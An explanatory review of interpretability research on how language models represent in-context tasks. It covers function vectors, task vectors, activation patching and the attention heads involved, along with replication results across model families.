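# Function vectors and task subspaces in language models, and whether the task is stored apart from its examples

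## In-context learning and what it would mean to store a task apart from its examples

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt and perform it without any change to its weights. If a prompt pairs a few English words with their French translations and ends on an unpaired English word, a capable model will usually answer in French, though nothing in the prompt mentions translation. Since 2023, researchers have found that if they copy a single vector from a model as it processes such a prompt and insert it into a prompt with no examples, the model will often still perform the task. They call this a task vector or, when it is built in a particular way, a function vector. This suggests that the model stores the task apart from the examples. How far that is true depends on what "apart" means, because the word covers several claims that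 need different experiments.

ICL has a wide sense and a narrow one. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, apply the term wherever earlier parts of a sequence help a model to predict later parts, which takes in following instructions, playing a role and working out what a pronoun refers to. Research on function vectors concerns the narrow case, in which the prompt lists input-output pairs and then a new input. The model has to infer the relation that the pairs share and apply it once more. For example:

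arrive:depart, small:big, common:

A good continuation is "rare". Each input-output pair is a demonstration. The task is to give the antonym. The example contents are the four words "arrive", "depart", "small" and "big", the query is "common", and the format is the arrangement of colons and commas. Small edits to the prompt change some of these but not others.

| Prompt | What differs from the original |
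|---|---|
| early:late, hot:cold, common: | Example contents |
| arrive:depart, small:big, ancient: | Query |
| arrive → depart; small → big; common → | Format |
| arrive:arriver, small:petit, common: | Task, and with it the output words |
| arrive:big, small:depart, common: | The pairing, and so the rule |

The prompt at the bottom of the table is a shuffled-label prompt. It is a useful control because it keeps every word, the query and the format of the original, and removes only the link between inputs and outputs. The French prompt shows a recurring problem in this research. A new task brings new output words, so a measurement that differs between two tasks may only reflect their different vocabularies. A model can even infer some tasks from the words alone, when the pairs are shuffled.

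### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The antonym prompt is ten tokens long if every word is one token. The model assigns a vector to each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model used in much of the early work, has 28 layers.

No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it, and the running total at a token position is the residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, used in their account of how the parts of a model communicate. For the last token of a prompt, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as

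$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its $j$-th attention head. The formula omits layer normalization, a rescaling step that matters little for the argument.

An MLP transforms the vector at each position independently, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head assigns weights to the current token and those before it, gathers information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at that position.

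In the antonym prompt, the final token is a colon, and the model predicts the next word from the residual stream at that position. This colon starts with the same token vector as every other colon, so any information there about antonyms or the word "depart" must have come through attention heads. GPT-J has 16 heads in each of its 28 layers, so 448 head outputs are added to the residual stream at that position.

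Elhage and colleagues show that where a head takes information from is separable from what information it takes, so a head that attends to "big" need not be copying the word "big". By the middle layers, the vector at "big" may also hold information that earlier layers computed, such as that this word is the opposite of the one before it, and a head could copy that without copying the word. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works in 64 or 128, so different heads can write to directions that do not overlap. What they write stays until a later layer removes it. One vector could therefore hold the task in some directions and the word "depart" in others, and storing the task "apart" would then mean storing it in separate directions of the same vector.

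### Reading an activation and changing it

Suppose a researcher gives a model thousands of prompts covering tasks such as antonyms, translation and plurals, and records the activation at the last colon of each prompt. The activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes there. The researcher can then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the task from the activation. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain information that identifies the task, in a form that a linear classifier can extract.

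High accuracy has at least two explanations other than a stored rule. First, the probe may have learned to recognize words. It could separate antonym prompts from French ones simply because only the French ones contain French. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard precaution, a control task in which researchers give word types random labels and test the probe on them. A probe that also learns the random labels is at least partly memorizing. Second, the model may contain the information without using it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, cites the common view that linear probes find features the model uses, while more complex probes may find features it does not. Later experiments weaken the claim about linear probes.

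Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the model's activations into features, which are recurring directions extracted by a second network. The features the probe relied on and those that drove the model's output overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features from the overlap flipped up to 27% of outputs, while removing equally large sets that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. Middle-layer activations influenced the count even though a linear probe could barely read it from them. The probe read the count accurately from final-layer activations, but changing those activations had no effect. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence for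 a claim that a vector does *not* contain something.

Instead of reading an activation, researchers can change it and see how the model's output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on a source prompt and save some activations, then run it on a destination prompt while overwriting the matching activations with the saved ones. They compare the output with that of an unpatched run on the destination prompt. If the source is the antonym prompt and the destination is its shuffled version, a rise in the probability of "rare" shows that the patched activation carries something that the shuffling destroyed. Both prompts contain the same four words, so the effect cannot come from their presence alone.

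However, if the source and destination prompts share the query "common", the saved activation may already contain the answer, "rare", and patching it in would transfer that answer rather than the task. To avoid this, researchers have to average activations over many prompts with different queries, or extract the vector with one query and test it on another.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes patching that restores behaviour in a corrupted prompt, which shows that an activation is sufficient, from patching that breaks behaviour in an intact prompt, which shows that it is necessary. Neither result implies the other. If two components can each produce the behaviour alone, restoring either one helps, but breaking either one has no effect because the other still works. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a result holds only for the kind of prompt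 tested. For example, a patch that restores antonyms in colon-separated lists of single words is evidence only about such lists.

### Four claims inside "stored apart"

When someone says that a model stores a task apart from its examples, they may mean any of these:

- An observer can read the task from the activation.
- The vector alone can induce the task in a prompt without the examples.
- The vector carries no example contents.
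- The vector stays the same when the examples or the format change.

Being able to read the task from a vector is the least demanding of them. A vector that stored the four words of the antonym prompt in order would satisfy it, because anyone who recovers "arrive, depart, small, big" can work out the task. Methods that use a second language model to describe an activation in words have the same limitation, since a correct description of the task might come from a stored rule or from an inference based on stored words.

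Inducing the task without the examples shows that the model uses the information in the activation. This is closer to what people mean by storage, and it is what made function vectors interesting. But it does not show that the rule is stored apart from the examples. If the vector were a compressed copy of the demonstrations, inserting it into an empty prompt would give the model its demonstrations back, and the model could do ICL on them as usual, with the same visible success as if the vector held only the rule.

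The claim about example contents therefore needs its own evidence, which is hard to get because the claim is negative. A researcher can show that "depart" is recoverable from a vector, but can't show that no method could recover it, only that increasingly good methods failed. The mean activation over hundreds of antonym prompts will also contain hardly any trace of "depart", because the word occurs in few of them, even if every individual activation perfectly records its own prompt. The mean is useful for inducing a task, but it is almost no evidence of what information the model held while reading a single prompt.

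A vector may be stable across new examples but not across new formats. Even if it has no trace of "depart", it might still differ according to whether colons or arrows separated the pairs. Vectors with thousands of entries can't be expected to match exactly, but researchers can measure whether vectors for one task lie closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks. A vector taken from colon-separated pairs may work when inserted into an ordinary English sentence, yet differ considerably from the vector the model would have computed for the same task in another format. Its success in the new setting therefore doesn't show whether the model has one representation of the task or several.

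### One position, or the whole model

All four claims concern a vector, usually the one at the last colon. The examples are still available to the model at other positions. The residual stream at the position of the word "depart" starts as the embedding of "depart", and a head at the final position can attend to it in any layer. Even if the vector at the final position contains no information about the word at layer 12, a head in layer 13 may copy it in.

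For the model as a whole, then, "apart" can only mean that the model stops using the example contents once it has the task, since those contents are still present. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) state this version explicitly in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They describe ICL as one step that turns the demonstrations into a vector independently of the query, and another that applies the vector to the query without direct access to the demonstrations. They note that the architecture does not enforce this division, since attention can reach both demonstrations and query in every layer.

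Deleting the demonstrations and supplying the vector tests whether the model *can* perform the task from the vector alone. It leaves open whether the model does so when the demonstrations are present. The model could reach the same answer either through the vector or by attending to the examples again. If so, restoring either route would be enough to produce the answer, and disabling only one would have no visible effect.

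Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, give a way to see how much a model retrieves directly from the demonstrations. They prove that the output of any attention head is the sum of two parts. One is the output the head would have had if it had ignored the demonstrations, scaled down by the share of attention that remains for the rest of the prompt. The other is what the head retrieves directly from the demonstrations. The split is exact for every input, but from the second layer on, the first part is also influenced by the demonstrations, because the query tokens have attended to them in earlier layers. When Xiong and colleagues measured which layers and positions mattered for performing a task, they found relatively few, but these were spread across the model and differed from task to task. This gives some reason to doubt that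 the last colon at one layer holds everything the model got from the examples.

### Selecting a known task or learning a new one

What a model could store as the task depends on what the examples contribute, and researchers disagree about that. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) set out three hypotheses in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* Under task selection, the model learned a stock of tasks in training, and the demonstrations only determine which one it uses. Under meta-learning, the model acquired a learning procedure in training and uses it to learn the task from the demonstrations. Their own proposal, which lies between these two, is that the model uses the demonstrations to select several known tasks and chains them into a new one.

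The classic evidence for selection is that shuffling the labels hardly hurts performance on some classification tasks. To test the selection account, Li and colleagues gave LLaMA2-70B classification tasks such as sorting film reviews by sentiment, but consistently replaced each label with an arbitrary word, such as "bar" for "negative". Such a task is very unlikely to have occurred in training. The model did little better than guessing with few demonstrations, but its score rose above 80% with more, so simple selection from a fixed stock of tasks cannot fully explain the result. They then kept the original labels and consistently turned the reviews into gibberish. The model scored at or below chance however many demonstrations it was given, while a basic statistical classifier trained on the same examples reached about 50%, against 41% for guessing. They conclude that the model was not running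 a general learning procedure. That seems too strong, because a learner that starts from the meanings of words would also fail once the words had none, and the classifier's margin over chance was small.

Their evidence for chaining is more suggestive than decisive. The model's performance on relabelled reviews correlated with its performance on the relabelling task alone, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.42. Familiar relabellings were easier than arbitrary ones. On a dataset with many categories, the model scored 84.5% when each label became one of its antonyms and 59.8% when it became a random word. All of this evidence comes from text classification with one family of models.

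The difference matters a lot for storage. A model that learned about antonyms in training needs very little from examples such as "arrive:depart, small:big". It can keep a pointer to the right task and discard the words. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies a precise version of this idea in small transformers trained on sequences from different random processes. It proposes that the task vector holds a probability for each process the model already knows, and that the vector need not keep the particular sequence that produced those probabilities.

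When a prompt pairs "dog" with 1 and "cat" with 2, no rule generates the pairs. The pairs are the task, so no experiment could find the task stored without the contents of its examples. Many classification tasks are mixed cases. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) separates recognizing which labels are possible from learning which label goes with which input, and attributes the two to largely different attention heads. A vector that held only the set of labels would get the model to answer "positive" or "negative" but would not help it choose between them. The antonym prompt is close to the selection end, as are most of the tasks on which researchers first tested function vectors. A compact vector without the examples had the best chance of working on these tasks.

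## How task vectors and function vectors are extracted and tested

Two research groups reported in 2023 that a single vector can replace the examples in a prompt. Both worked with the residual stream at the last token of a prompt, where the model predicts its answer. Hendel and colleagues saved the entire vector at that position and used it to overwrite the corresponding vector in a prompt without examples. Todd and colleagues built a vector from the outputs of a few attention heads and added it to the existing vector. Both experiments test whether a vector can induce a task without the examples, but not whether it also contains information from them.

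### Overwriting one hidden state

Let $S$ be the demonstrations, $x$ the query and $T$ the model. Hendel and colleagues write their two-step account of ICL as

$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$$

$\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta$, and $f$ applies $\theta$ to the query. In this version, the first $L$ layers compute $\theta$ at the last token, and the remaining layers use it.

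In an ordinary run, attention can mix the two steps, so Hendel and colleagues keep the real query out of the first and the demonstrations out of the second:

1. They give the model the demonstrations (apple → red, lime → green), then a dummy query such as "plum", then an arrow. They save the residual stream at the arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta$.
2. They give the model a second prompt that contains only the real query, "corn", and an arrow.
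3. At layer $L$ of this second run, they overwrite the vector at the arrow with $\theta$ and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model now answers "yellow", it must have taken the task from $\theta$ and the query from the word "corn". The first prompt did not contain "corn", so $\theta$ cannot hold the answer to that query, and the second prompt has no demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query in the first run instead of using a dummy query, but accuracy was poor.

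They chose $L$ by testing different layers on a development set and keeping the best one. Performance peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all three LLaMA models, although the smallest has 32 layers and the largest 60. The study covered seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The 18 tasks were simple and had single-token answers, such as finding the next letter of the alphabet, translating a word, forming a plural or naming a capital.

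Across all seven models, the procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary ICL. With only the query, accuracy was 10–20%. The results for LLaMA 13B show how much the tasks vary:

| Task (LLaMA 13B) | Query only | Query and vector | Query and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present tense to gerund | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
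| Last letter of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| First letter of a list | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Next letter of the alphabet | 31% | 100% | 94% |
| Mean of all 18 tasks | 15% | 79% | 87% |

The gerund result is about as strong as it could be, because the model never produced a gerund without the vector and did as well with the vector as with the demonstrations. The perfect score on the first letter of a list is much weaker evidence, because the model already scored 77% from the query alone. Some results in other models were poor. For example, Pythia 2.8B translated 76% of English words into Spanish with demonstrations but only 26% with the vector.

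These runs leave out the demonstrations, so they can't show whether the model relies more on the vector or the demonstrations when it has both. Hendel and colleagues therefore left the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another. In one test, the demonstrations changed verbs from present to past tense, the vector came from the gerund task, and the model produced gerunds with 95% accuracy. In two other pairs of tasks, accuracy on the inserted task was 77% and 78%. The vector clearly outweighs the demonstrations when they conflict, but the comparison is uneven because inserting the vector also erases whatever the last token had gathered from the demonstrations up to that layer. A model might still use both when they agree.

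### Summing the outputs of a few heads

Todd and colleagues first averaged the residual stream at the last token over a set of antonym prompts and added this mean to prompts without examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The mean contains everything the model typically computes at that position, including much that is unrelated to antonyms. To get a more effective vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task to the last token.

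They began by averaging what each head writes at the last token when the prompt is intact. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, with $P_t$ a set of prompts for task $t$, the mean output is

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Extraction used 100 prompts per task, each with ten demonstrations, and included only prompts that the model answered correctly. Averaging over these prompts removes most of what is specific to any one query or demonstration.

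Next, they ran the model on a shuffled-label prompt $\tilde p$, such as "arrive:big, small:depart, common:". They replaced the output of a single head with its mean from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose. This is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE):

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

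Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's probability for $y$. For example, if "rare" had a probability of 10% after the shuffled antonym prompt and 14% with the head's usual output restored, the CIE would be 0.04.

One prompt or one task could favour a head by accident, so they averaged this quantity over the shuffled prompts $\tilde P_t$ of each task and then over the set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$. The result is the average indirect effect (AIE):

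$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \; \operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t} \; \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

The GPT-J experiment used 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. Even the head with the highest average indirect effect (AIE) raised the probability of the right answer by an average of only about 5.3 percentage points in GPT-J and 3.7 in Llama 2 70B.

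The heads with the highest AIE form a set $\mathcal{A}$, and the function vector for a task is the sum of their mean outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Todd and colleagues used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads because adding more helped little for most tasks. They raised the number roughly in proportion for larger models, to 20 in Llama 2 7B, 50 in Llama 2 13B and GPT-NeoX, and 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. Within each model, the set of heads is the same for every task, so GPT-J's antonym and French vectors are sums over the same ten heads and differ only in those heads' average outputs.

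To apply the vector, they add it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, at one layer:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

Todd and colleagues usually insert the sum of the ten heads' mean outputs into GPT-J at layer 9, although the heads are in different layers, including 8, 12 and 24. Some of the information therefore arrives much earlier than in a normal run. To check whether this matters, they instead added each head's mean output at the head's own layer. On prompts without examples, this change made little difference to GPT-J's performance on most tasks, though it did worse on English to French and better on past tenses.

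### Accuracy over six tasks

The main results cover antonyms, capitalization, country to capital, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Todd and colleagues added the vector about a third of the way through each model, at layer 9 in GPT-J, layer 15 in GPT-NeoX and layer 26 in Llama 2 70B. They used shuffled-label prompts with ten demonstrations and zero-shot prompts, which contain only the query.

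| Model | Addition | Shuffled-label accuracy | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J | Layer mean | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J | Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | None | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | Function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten intact demonstrations. The 57.5% for GPT-J is therefore the share of its ICL successes that the vector reproduces, and accuracy over all queries would be lower wherever ICL fails. Todd and colleagues found that the vector's effect in GPT-J was nearly the same without this filter. They also scored only the first token of an answer, so a model that began a long French word correctly would get credit for the whole word.

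Accuracy varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. In another experiment on zero-shot prompts, GPT-J's function vectors reached 83.2% on capitals but only 19.7% on past tenses. Over 34 additional tasks, mean zero-shot accuracy was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. A few vectors had almost no effect in GPT-J, including those for synonyms, for the sentiment of film reviews and for the sport an athlete plays.

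The 9.5% for the layer mean looks hard to reconcile with the result of Hendel and colleagues, who recovered most of GPT-J's ICL accuracy with a vector from a whole layer. The most likely explanation is that they replaced the existing hidden state, so the later layers received the kind of input that an ICL prompt would have given them. The layer mean was instead added to the existing hidden state, which doubles whatever the two have in common and leaves the original prompt's influence in place. The two studies also differ in their prompts, tasks and choice of layers, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The low score is therefore only weak evidence that the whole hidden state doesn't carry the task.

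### Why the vector does better when shuffled examples are present

Adding the function vector raises GPT-J's accuracy by about 52 percentage points both with shuffled demonstrations and with none. Accuracy reaches 90.8% in the first case and 57.5% in the second because, without the vector, GPT-J is already more accurate with shuffled demonstrations than with none.

A shuffled prompt still shows what kind of answer is expected. If the task is to name capitals, the countries are paired with the wrong capitals, but the prompt still shows that each answer is a single capital city. A zero-shot prompt doesn't show this. When Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the query "Sunday" and a blank answer, it repeated "Sunday". The vector therefore has to supply both the kind of answer and the rule in a zero-shot prompt, but only the rule in a shuffled one.

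The layer mean fits this account. It raises GPT-J's accuracy by 40 points on shuffled prompts but only 4 on zero-shot prompts, so it evidently carries some task information that becomes useful once the prompt shows what an answer looks like.

How Todd and colleagues select heads may add to the difference. A head scores well only if its normal output restores something that shuffling destroyed. A head that conveyed only "the answer is a capital city" would convey much the same information in a shuffled prompt, so replacing its output would change little and the head probably wouldn't be selected. This can explain only part of the difference, because many function vectors contain information about the task's output words.

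The pattern is different in Llama 2 70B, where the vector adds 76 points on zero-shot prompts and 44 on shuffled ones, bringing accuracy on the shuffled prompts close to its ceiling. The larger model depends much less on the demonstrations for format and answer type, but the experiment doesn't show whether its vectors hold more information or its later layers use them better.

### Why the effect collapses in late layers

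Todd and colleagues also added the vector at each layer in turn. Accuracy was highest when they added it at early and middle layers, and fell to almost zero about two thirds of the way through the model. The drop came around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B and after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. The largest models had the strongest effects and the steepest drop.

Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers computation in the middle layers, which combine it with the query to find the answer. If they add it after those layers, no remaining component can use it. If the vector instead directly made output words such as "rare" more likely, adding it in the last layers should work at least as well as adding it in the early ones, because the residual stream carries additions forward.

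Antonyms provide a separate argument. In some older work on word embeddings, adding a fixed vector to one word gives a related word, such as a country's capital. Suppose a vector $v$ did this for antonyms. If $w$ is the embedding of "big" and $w'$ that of "small", then

$$w + v = w' \quad \text{and} \quad w' + v = w$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $2v = 0$, so $v$ would have to be zero and the two words identical. Yet a single antonym function vector can turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big". The model must therefore process the vector nonlinearly.

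The vector's effect on probabilities also depends on the query. When Todd and colleagues added the capital-city vector to a prompt about South Africa, the log-probability of the first part of "Pretoria" rose by 4.7, compared with 1.3 for "London". If the vector just made capital cities more likely, the gap between the two increases would not be so large.

The vector's size may explain some of the late collapse. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steering off Course* that a sum of a few head outputs can be small compared with the residual stream. If the residual stream is larger in later layers, the same vector has less effect there. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by overwriting the residual stream, and their vectors also worked best in the middle layers. But their vectors may do worse in late layers for another reason, since the saved vector may already hold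 the answer to "plum" by then.

On balance, the layer profile is good evidence that the vector is an input to further computation. It does not show whether the vector is a rule or a compressed version of the examples, because the later layers would have to process either one.

### How far later studies have replicated the results

These early results come from older models, including GPT-J (2021) and Llama 2 (2023). Researchers have since found the same effect in newer model families, but it is far less regular than the 2023 averages suggest.

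Da Silva and colleagues ran the broadest test, trying the two methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These included versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. For each pair of model and task, they compared zero-shot accuracy with the vector to accuracy with five demonstrations and no vector. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the vector reached a given share of the five-demonstration accuracy.

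| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, searched settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default settings, which follow Todd and colleagues, use few heads and add the vector at its original size. For the searched settings, Da Silva and colleagues tried up to 1,024 heads and multiplied the vector by factors from 0.5 to 64. Every row uses the best layer for each pair, and the searched row also uses the best combination of heads and strength. Choosing the best settings this way favors the methods, but about a quarter of the pairs still never reached half of the ordinary accuracy.

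Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind both methods are flawed. The table supports that conclusion if the goal is a dependable way to control a model. It is weaker evidence on whether models store tasks in vectors, because the search raised the share of near-complete recoveries from 20% to 52%, so many of the failures came from the settings. But the settings that worked sometimes weaken the original claim that a small group of heads carries the task. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, which is half the heads in the model. A vector built from that many heads might still hold the task.

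Some of the variation is systematic. Translation out of English was the hardest task for function vectors and needed more heads than the others. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Further training that turns a base model into an assistant tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural feature that clearly explained the differences between models.

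Smaller studies have applied the head-selection procedure to newer models. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025), which compares extracted vectors with trained ones, applies it to three Llama 3 models, using 100 heads in each. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) obtains function vectors from both written instructions and demonstrations, and finds that the two kinds rely on partly different heads.

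*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports higher scores for base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The vectors reached 82–98% on past tenses and 85–100% on plurals. On hypernyms, where the answer to "dog" might be "animal", accuracy ranged from 8.5% in the base Llama model to 90.2% in the base Gemma model. However, this is a looser replication, because Nadaf subtracted the mean hidden state of zero-shot prompts from that of ICL prompts, instead of selecting heads, and reported the best result over all layers and strengths. The zero-shot prompts also named the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vector had to strengthen an instruction that was already present, which is easier than supplying a missing one. Accuracy with the vector correlated strongly with accuracy without it (0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model), so the vectors mostly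 helped with tasks the model could already do to some extent.

The closest repeat of the overwriting procedure is by Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. They used Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion, kept the dummy query, and again found that middle layers worked best. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, zero-shot accuracy rose when the vectors came from prompts with more demonstrations, roughly as the models' ordinary ICL accuracy did. The other two tasks were to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. The Gemma models became much better at counting with more demonstrations in the prompt, but a vector taken after 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of that accuracy.

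## The attention heads that read the task from the examples

Todd and colleagues chose the heads that make up a function vector (FV heads) by their effect on the answer. This selection method doesn't show how the heads get the task from the demonstrations.

An older explanation of in-context learning is that attention heads copy tokens from earlier in the prompt. An induction head attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict it again. In the prompt "arrive:depart, small:big, common:", an induction head at the last colon would attend to "depart" and "big", the words after the two earlier colons. Copying either word would give a wrong answer. In a prompt for classifying film reviews, however, the words after the earlier colons are "positive" and "negative", and copying them at least limits the model to the right two labels.

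### Removing induction heads and FV heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with FV heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. If $r'_i$ is the second occurrence of token $r_i$, an induction head at $r'_i$ should attend to $r_{i+1}$, the token that came next the first time. A head's induction score is the total attention it places this way:

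$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

They scaled the score to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged it over 1,000 sequences. Random tokens have no meaning in common, so the score measures only literal matching. The FV score is the average indirect effect that Todd and colleagues used.

Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both the function vector (FV) score and the induction score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both sets, and in the other five the sets overlapped by 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the typical FV head was around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranked about as high on the FV score.

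This correlation complicates any test that removes heads. Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average over many prompts. Removing FV heads hurt few-shot accuracy most, but removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random ones. They then repeated the test but kept the top 2% of the other kind in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds mattered about equally.

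This is good evidence that literal copying contributes little to few-shot accuracy in the larger models. But the comparison somewhat favors FV heads, because the FV score already measures how much a head helps with few-shot answers, while the induction score only describes where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt tested accuracy on tasks they hadn't used to find the heads, which rules out overfitting to particular tasks but doesn't remove this advantage.

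Earlier studies credited induction heads with ICL partly because they measured ICL in the wide sense instead, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered this score more than removing FV heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew.

The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and FV heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as FV heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that learning induction helps models learn the FV mechanism, but they did not test this by suppressing induction heads during training. Some FV heads also never had a high induction score. Yin and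 Steinhardt add that these heads may keep doing induction alongside something else, and that their induction scores may fall because their attention is more spread out. The induction score is measured on random tokens, so it would also fall if a head switched from matching identical tokens to matching similar meanings.

### Recognizing the labels and choosing between them

For classification tasks, Yang and colleagues give a more detailed account of what the heads contribute. Their method, Task Subspace Logit Attribution, scores every head for task recognition (which labels are possible) and task learning (which label goes with which input).

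Yang and colleagues define the task subspace using unembedding vectors. A model has one of these vectors for each token in its vocabulary, and it scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final residual stream. When the labels are "positive" and "negative", the task subspace is the plane spanned by their two unembedding vectors. "Label subspace" is a clearer name, since the plane comes from the output words and not from experiments on which directions carry the task.

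A head's task-recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies in the label subspace. Its task-learning score measures how far the output favours the correct label over each wrong one, on average, divided by the task-recognition score. If $a$ is the head's output, $P$ the projection onto the label subspace, $u_y$ the unembedding vector of label $y$ and $y^*$ the correct label, then

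$$\mathrm{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{TL} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

Suppose, for example, that the two unembedding vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, and that "positive" is correct. A head that adds 3 units in both directions has a task-recognition score of about 4.2 and a task-learning score of 0, because it raises both labels equally. A head that adds 1 unit toward "positive" and subtracts 1 from "negative" scores about 1.4 on each. If its output were a tenth as large, its task-learning score would still be 1.4, so heads that write very little can still have high task-learning scores.

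Yang and colleagues tested the top 3% of heads of each kind on seven classification datasets, mainly in Llama 3 8B. When they removed the task-recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the permitted labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the task-learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%, as the model more often chose the wrong label. Task-recognition heads also attend more to the labels in the demonstrations, and task-learning heads attend more to the query, which fits these roles.

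Yang and colleagues also scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts but kept the labels. Removing the task-learning heads then had little effect, presumably because the model had no mapping left to learn. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", removing the task-recognition heads had little effect. They take these results as further evidence that the two functions are independent. But the second result is hard to reconcile with their finding that the model uses much the same task-recognition heads for different datasets. If these heads picked up whatever labels a prompt contained, removing them should have mattered for "0" and "1" too.

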